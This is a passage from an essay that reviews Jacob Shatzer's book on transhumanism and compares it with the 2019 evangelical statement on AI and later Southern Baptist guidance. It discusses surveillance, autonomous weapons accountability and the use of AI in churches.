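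Companies in this trade always want more data, so they get people to use devices such as fitness trackers and home assistants for more of life. Zuboff describes a cycle by which these companies overcome resistance. They start taking data without permission, wait for people to get used to it, change their practices where they must, and continue the original project. Her example is Google's Street View, which photographed the world's streets. Shatzer jokes that readers who see no privacy problem there have probably got used to it already. This is unfair as an argument, because it treats disagreement as evidence that the reader has got used to the practice.

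He finds Zuboff's case convincing and adds a comparison with human organs, which most people accept nobody should buy or sell. "Perhaps", he writes, turning some things into data violates human dignity in the same way, and certain types of data need a similar status. He knows that people trade organs illegally, but says that calling this a black market still reminds everyone of something.

The comparison is attractive because the usual rule on organs forbids selling them but allows giving them away. Under a similar rule for data, a patient could donate her medical records to researchers, but no company could trade in them. Shatzer doesn't say which data he means, though, and a ban on sales would miss much of what worries Zuboff. On her account, companies profit from predictions, so a company could keep every record, sell only the predictions, and still obey the ban. The rule would have to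 cover what companies may do with the data, and the comparison with organs gives little guidance on that.

The review's other idea comes from Wendell Berry's story "Watch with Me", which Shatzer quotes between his paragraphs on Zuboff. Thacker Hample, known as Nightlife, is mentally unstable and upset because a revival meeting has refused to let him preach. He picks up Tol Proudfoot's loaded gun and walks into the woods. Tol and some neighbours follow him into the next day, keeping him in sight. Eventually Nightlife preaches his sermon to them. Tol unloads the gun and politely hands it back for him to admire, and they all go to dinner.

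Shatzer grants that the neighbours also want to change Nightlife's behaviour, but he says they do it out of love and for Nightlife's good, while companies do it for profit. A surveillance company remembers people for its own purposes, whereas the neighbours "re-member" Nightlife by bringing him back into the community.

Good motives can't be the whole difference, because a government may also watch people for their own good, as may a charity that puts cameras in old people's bedrooms. Berry's story has better safeguards. Nightlife knows the handful of men watching him and could see them if he turned round. They share the danger because they are within range of the gun, and they stop watching when the danger is over. Few systems that collect data could meet those conditions, however kind the people who run them.

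### China and autonomous weapons

Shatzer's account of the companies that build AI comes mostly from Amy Webb's *The Big Nine*. Webb divides the leading firms into six American ones, which mean well but must satisfy investors quickly, and three Chinese ones, which their government controls. She wants Western countries to invest more, so that their companies can serve the common good as well as profit. This is hard to reconcile with Zuboff's account, because more public money might make Google less hurried but wouldn't by itself stop it from selling predictions. Shatzer himself asks Christians to consider how to align technology with love of neighbour, in their societies as well as in their private lives.

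In Webb's worst scenario, China comes to dominate the West and then eliminates it. Shatzer says only time will tell, but he is less guarded when he turns to war. Following Lee, he says modern AI needs data, computing power and good engineers. The last two are easier to get, he says, so data will decide the contest, and China's internet has gathered much more of it. He says the West led while researchers were discovering how the technology worked, but "now China has the clear edge." His footnote cites Lee, though the sentence reads as Shatzer's own judgement.

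That judgement now looks wrong, because computing power was not the easy part. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and Liang Wenfeng, who founded the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, has said that his problem is getting chips, not money. This evidence doesn't show who has more data.

The mistake matters because people often hurry when they fear losing a race, and Shatzer introduces the subject with Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Shatzer's plea for neighbour love doesn't depend on China being ahead. If anything, Christians can make that plea more easily when nobody can tell them that China already leads.

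On weapons, Shatzer relies on Paul Scharre, a former soldier who has worked on American policy and wrote *Army of None*. Scharre reports that more than ninety countries have drones and more than thirty have defensive weapons that can act by themselves under human supervision. Israel's Harpy drone searches a wide area for an enemy radar and destroys it without human approval. Scharre thinks military AI could save lives by making war more precise, but he warns against a rush to autonomous killing because war demands an understanding of context that seems to require a human being.

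The Harpy is a fairly easy case because it targets equipment. A machine that had to tell a fighter from a farmer with a rifle would need much more of the judgement Scharre has in mind. His argument also depends on what machines can't yet do, so it would weaken if they became better than tired soldiers at reading a battlefield.

Shatzer could offer a reason that would not weaken. If only persons can obey or disobey God, a weapon can't be guilty of a wrongful killing, and some human must answer for it. He doesn't draw this conclusion, and it wouldn't forbid every autonomous weapon, because the officer who launched one could accept the blame. But it would rule out any arrangement in which everyone involved can blame the machine.

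Shatzer asks what policy could limit autonomous weapons internationally. Governments have discussed that question at United Nations meetings in Geneva since 2014. In 2019 they endorsed guiding principles, including one that makes humans responsible for decisions to use weapons, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. The principles are not law, and the United States and Russia have resisted a binding treaty.

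## What does he ask of churches, and how does it compare with the 2019 evangelical statement?

Shatzer organizes the second half of *Transhumanism and the Image of God* around four questions: "What is real?", "Where is real?", "Who is real?" and "Am I real?" Joey Cochran writes in his review for the Center for Pastor Theologians that these chapters look at how technology is changing people's ideas of experience, place, relationships and the self.

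These questions concern churches because Shatzer thinks shaping people is "just another way of talking about discipleship", a line Jeph Holloway quotes in his Baptist Standard review. If a phone trains its owner's desires, it does the same kind of work as a church, usually for more hours a week. Holloway adds that most people are already immersed in practices that make important Christian practices harder. If Shatzer is right about the liturgy of control, habits have more power over people than arguments do, so a sermon against phones won't achieve much, and church members need other habits to counteract the ones they have.

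An ordinary congregation can supply some of them. A phone lets its user mentally leave a dull room and hear only from people she likes. If she goes to the same church every Sunday, she stays in one place with people she didn't choose, including one or two she would rather avoid. The neighbours in Wendell Berry's story keep Nightlife company in this way, and none of them controls how the day goes.

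The purpose of such habits also differs from that of transhumanism. Holloway points out that Christians and transhumanists both think human beings need to change. Transhumanists want "morphological freedom", the freedom to alter their bodies with any technology they like. Shatzer says God's plan is for people to become new by being united with Christ, so they receive the new self rather than design it.

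Holloway calls the book balanced and accessible but doesn't assess its advice. Sloane wants more on how Christians might use digital tools well. Cochran finds Shatzer conservative about adopting technology. He thinks Christians will have to settle somewhere between complete isolation and full synthesis, and he warns of a slippery slope that begins with smartwatches and virtual churches.

Shatzer's own standard is that a tool should help a community towards a good the tool doesn't define. This is more useful to a pastor than a slippery-slope argument, which doesn't help him decide where to stop. Suppose a church streams its services. The stream lets a woman who can't leave her bed take part in a community she would otherwise lose, but it may also make it easier for a healthy family down the road to withdraw. The standard gives a sensible answer in both cases, but somebody has to know each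 household's situation, and in a church of two thousand perhaps nobody does. Following Shatzer's advice would take a lot of pastoral time.

### The twelve articles

The ERLC released its statement of principles on AI in Washington on 11 April 2019. Jason Thacker, then the commission's creative director, led the project (Strode, 2019, *ERLC's AI statement voices hope, concern*). He developed the five-page document with help from experts in theology, technology, law and medicine, according to Religion News Service's *Evangelicals raise spiritual questions about artificial intelligence*. About 65 evangelical leaders endorsed it at first, according to Christianity Today's *The Gospel of AI* (2019).

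In each article, the signatories affirm some things, deny others and cite Bible passages. ERLC's *What just happened?*, an explainer from the time of the launch, lists the subjects: the image of God, AI as technology, AI's relationship to humanity, medicine, bias, sexuality, work, data and privacy, security, war, public policy, and the future of AI.

On human dignity, the signatories affirm that God made every human being in his image with equal worth and moral agency, and they say nobody should attribute that worth or agency to technology. They also deny that AI will ever equal human beings in worth. Shatzer's covenant test supports the same conclusion, but he offers a reason and leaves a little room for doubt, while the signatories leave none. Cutter could agree with them that only God creates life and still ask how they know that God will never give a machine a soul.

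The 2019 evangelical statement is most useful on accountability. Article 3 says that God will judge only humans, both for what they do and for what their tools do. Article 10 applies this to war, where "human agents bear full moral responsibility for any actions taken by the system". Shatzer's view of persons supports this conclusion about weapons, but he didn't draw it.

The article on war leaves much unspecified, though. It requires "human oversight or review" of any lethal action that AI carries out or substantially enables. An officer who approves each strike meets that requirement, but on a generous reading, an officer who looks at the records the next morning does too. The article also doesn't specify how to divide the blame between the officer who launched a weapon and the engineers who built it.

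On work, the signatories deny that a person's worth depends only on economic contribution, which is also Shatzer's main point. They go further than he does by asking churches to help care for people who lose their jobs, and to encourage employers and governments to invest in people so that they can go on contributing. The signatories also reject "lives of pure leisure", even if society becomes rich enough to afford them. That needn't rule out a basic income, since the same article counts unpaid service as work, and someone who receives a basic income can still look after her father or coach a team.

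Article 8 treats privacy and personal property as "intertwined individual rights" that governments and companies should not violate, even for the common good. This fits badly with Shatzer's comparison between data and human organs, because people may normally sell their property. But the signatories also say that consent, though necessary, isn't enough to make the use of someone's data ethical. That is much closer to the thinking behind bans on selling organs, which apply even to willing sellers.

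### Shatzer's part in the statement

Shatzer signed the 2019 statement. The theological journal *Kairos* published a Croatian translation, *Umjetna inteligencija*, in 2023, with an introduction by Miroslav Balint-Feudvarski. Its list of "some of the signatories" includes Shatzer, associate professor of theological studies at Union University, and three others from Union: the president, Samuel Oliver; the dean of arts and sciences, Hunter Baker; and the moral philosopher C. Ben Mitchell. The list also includes Tony Reinke, whom Shatzer quotes in his book, and John Stonestreet, who interviewed Shatzer about the book later in the month the statement was released.

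The list doesn't show when Shatzer signed the statement or whether he helped draft it. The statement was a project of the ERLC's Research Institute, where he gave a paper that year, so he had some contact with the people involved. His book also came out in April 2019, but that isn't evidence of influence in either direction, because publishers finish books months before they appear and the drafters could have reached similar views from the same Bible passages.

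His later connection with Thacker is easier to document. In November 2022, ERLC (2022) announced that Thacker and Mitchell would edit Essentials in Christian Ethics, a series of short introductory books, and that Shatzer was under contract to write one of them. Shatzer's page at B&H Academic, the series' publisher, lists *Biblical Ethics: A Short Companion* as "by C. Ben Mitchell, Jacob Shatzer, Jason Thacker", but a bookseller's entry names Shatzer as the author and the other two as editors. The book is a primer on how to draw ethics from the Bible, so it shows that Thacker and Shatzer have worked together, but not that they did so on AI.

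### Is technology neutral?

In Article 2, the signatories deny "that the use of AI is morally neutral" and reject any application that degrades another human being. At the launch, Thacker said that "nowhere in scripture do you see the tool itself being condemned", and that human beings are the ones who are sinful and broken. On this view, a Christian should ask what she is using AI for and whom it affects.

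Shatzer asks how using a technology affects the user. If a man spends ten years telling a voice assistant to turn on the lights and read him the weather, he degrades nobody, so Article 2 of the 2019 statement gives him no reason to stop. Shatzer would want to know whether he has become less patient with his wife, who can't always respond right away.

The two positions are compatible, because a tool can encourage a bad habit without being guilty of anything. The signatories also warn in their preamble that people can design tools, as well as use them, in ways that dishonour God. Thacker came closer still to Shatzer when he compared AI with the golden calf that the Israelites worship in Exodus. Only the Israelites sinned, but someone had made the calf to be worshipped, and that purpose is a fair example of what Shatzer calls a tool's governing logic.

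In Article 12, the signatories deny that AI "will make us more or less human", which is harder to reconcile with the fear in Shatzer's book that digital technology produces "technological people". He could sign that sentence if it concerns our status as persons, because he thinks God gives personhood and technology can't take it away. A person can keep that status while becoming lazier, lonelier and worse at listening. But a churchgoer who read the sentence quickly might conclude that her phone can't do her much harm, which is the belief Shatzer wrote his book to challenge.

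### What critics said about the statement

David Brenner, a lawyer and founding member of the group AI and Faith, told Christianity Today that the statement was "a pioneering move", strong on theology and theory but weaker on the practical problems that new technology raises. Tripp Parker, a machine-learning leader at Amazon who reviewed the text before publication and signed it, found it "anemic" on how sin affects the development of AI. Michael Paulus of Seattle Pacific University thought Christians would need to say more about how technologies change people's understanding of themselves. Shatzer writes about this subject, so his book supplies some of what Paulus found missing.

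Thacker replied in ERLC's *Nine months later* that most of the criticism concerned issues the statement didn't address directly, and that the drafters had kept it concise and wanted it to be timeless. That is a good answer to anyone who wanted a thirteenth article, but it works less well as a defense of the articles they did write. With two or three more words, the drafters could have said whether a human must approve a lethal strike beforehand, and the answer would not have become outdated.

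Other critics thought the theology was too narrow. Thacker said this was intentional, because the drafters weren't claiming to speak for all evangelicals. The title supports his explanation, since it says "An Evangelical Statement" rather than "The Evangelical Statement".

Critics also complained about the choice of signatories. S. Joshua Swamidass, an evangelical who works on AI at Washington University in St. Louis, called the document disappointing in an opinion piece, *Evangelicals take on artificial intelligence*. One participant in a Peaceful Science forum thread, *The "Evangelical" Statement on AI*, counted 15 pastors and 29 people from universities among the signatories. Another could find nobody with a background in computer science except, possibly, "one guy from Amazon". The list in *Kairos* does include Michael Covington, a retired senior researcher at the University of Georgia's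 Institute for Artificial Intelligence, but the critics were right about the general balance. That balance matters more for the articles on bias and security than for the article on the image of God, where pastors and theologians are the relevant experts.

### Southern Baptist guidance since 2019

In June 2023, about seven months after ChatGPT appeared, church delegates at the Southern Baptist Convention's annual meeting overwhelmingly approved a resolution, *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies* (2023). An ERLC spokesperson said this made the convention the first national denomination to adopt a definitive statement on the ethics of AI, according to The Baptist Paper's *SBC messengers adopt historic resolution on the ethics of AI* (2023). Such resolutions are not binding, as a former head of the ERLC explains in Christian Post's *So. Baptist Convention makes official statement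 on dangers of AI* (2023), but they are a serious indication of what Southern Baptists agree on.

The resolution quotes the 2019 statement and adds to it. The resolution states that people design these tools with particular values in mind, and that the tools "shape us in subtle, yet meaningful ways". It also states that being human is a status God grants and doesn't depend merely on abilities. Shatzer had argued for both ideas, but the resolution doesn't cite him.

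The ERLC's research team went further in 2025 with a guide for churches, *The Work of Our Hands*. They write that "we are discipled by our tools" and work through twelve situations a pastor might face. The guide is much closer to the practical help that Brenner and Sloane asked for.

One case concerns church planters, who start new congregations, often while working other jobs, and have little time to prepare sermons. One planter knows a pastor who preaches lightly edited AI drafts. The team calls it generally unwise and unethical to let AI replace preparation. A preacher is supposed to be changed by the text before he explains it to anyone else, so he should study first and use AI afterwards, if at all. The objection applies even to an excellent draft, because it concerns what the pastor misses by not writing the sermon himself. Shatzer has the same worry about the software that plans his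 students' schedules.

Elsewhere the team is more permissive. They think a church with many new migrants can use AI translation well if a native speaker checks written texts and the church tries to raise up a leader who speaks the language. A young pastor may hand routine administration to an AI assistant, but he should ask whether people will think they are dealing with him personally, and whether a volunteer would have liked the job. The team advises against software that gathers outside information about visitors who left parts of a welcome card blank. They say a ban alone won't be enough for a lonely teenager who has become attached to a chatbot, and they recommend honest conversation, shared access to his devices and professional help where needed.

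The team repeats that AI is "not neutral" in many of these answers, but doesn't always mean the same thing by it. In the sermon case, it means partly that developers train the systems in ways that favour certain interpretations, perhaps against Baptist beliefs. A company could address that complaint by training a model on Baptist books. But a pastor who relied on it would still miss out on the hours of studying the text himself, and Shatzer's account of formation explains that loss.

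At the end of the guide, the team recommends three books: Shatzer's *Transhumanism and the Image of God*, one by John Lennox and one by Thacker. This is the clearest evidence that Shatzer's work has reached the people who write Southern Baptist guidance, but it doesn't show that they took their ideas from him. They write that people often seek more technology to solve the problems technology has caused, which is very like his remark about buying another gadget. But they also say that new tools bring "ecological" change and don't simply add something to what was there before. The critic Neil Postman was drawing that contrast in the 1990s, so Shatzer and the ERLC may have been reading the same books.

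Thacker's own emphasis has moved toward Shatzer's. He was the main drafter of the *Brentwood Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Christian Ministry*, which Southern Baptist leaders prepared at a meeting in April 2026 and Lifeway, the convention's publishing arm, released on 8 June. In 2019 the signatories had denied that the *use* of AI is neutral. The *Brentwood Statement*, which doesn't mention Shatzer, says that technology itself is "not morally neutral" and that churches must think about what these tools are doing "for us and to us".

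Two days later, messengers at the convention's annual meeting in Orlando adopted a resolution on gathered worship, according to Baptist Standard's *SBC adopts set of hot-button resolutions, elects officers* (2026). The Baptist Messenger (2026) reported that it affirmed the importance of in-person church amid the growth of technology. Shatzer's chapters on place and relationships support that position, but pastors had good reason to vote for the resolution even if they didn't know his work.
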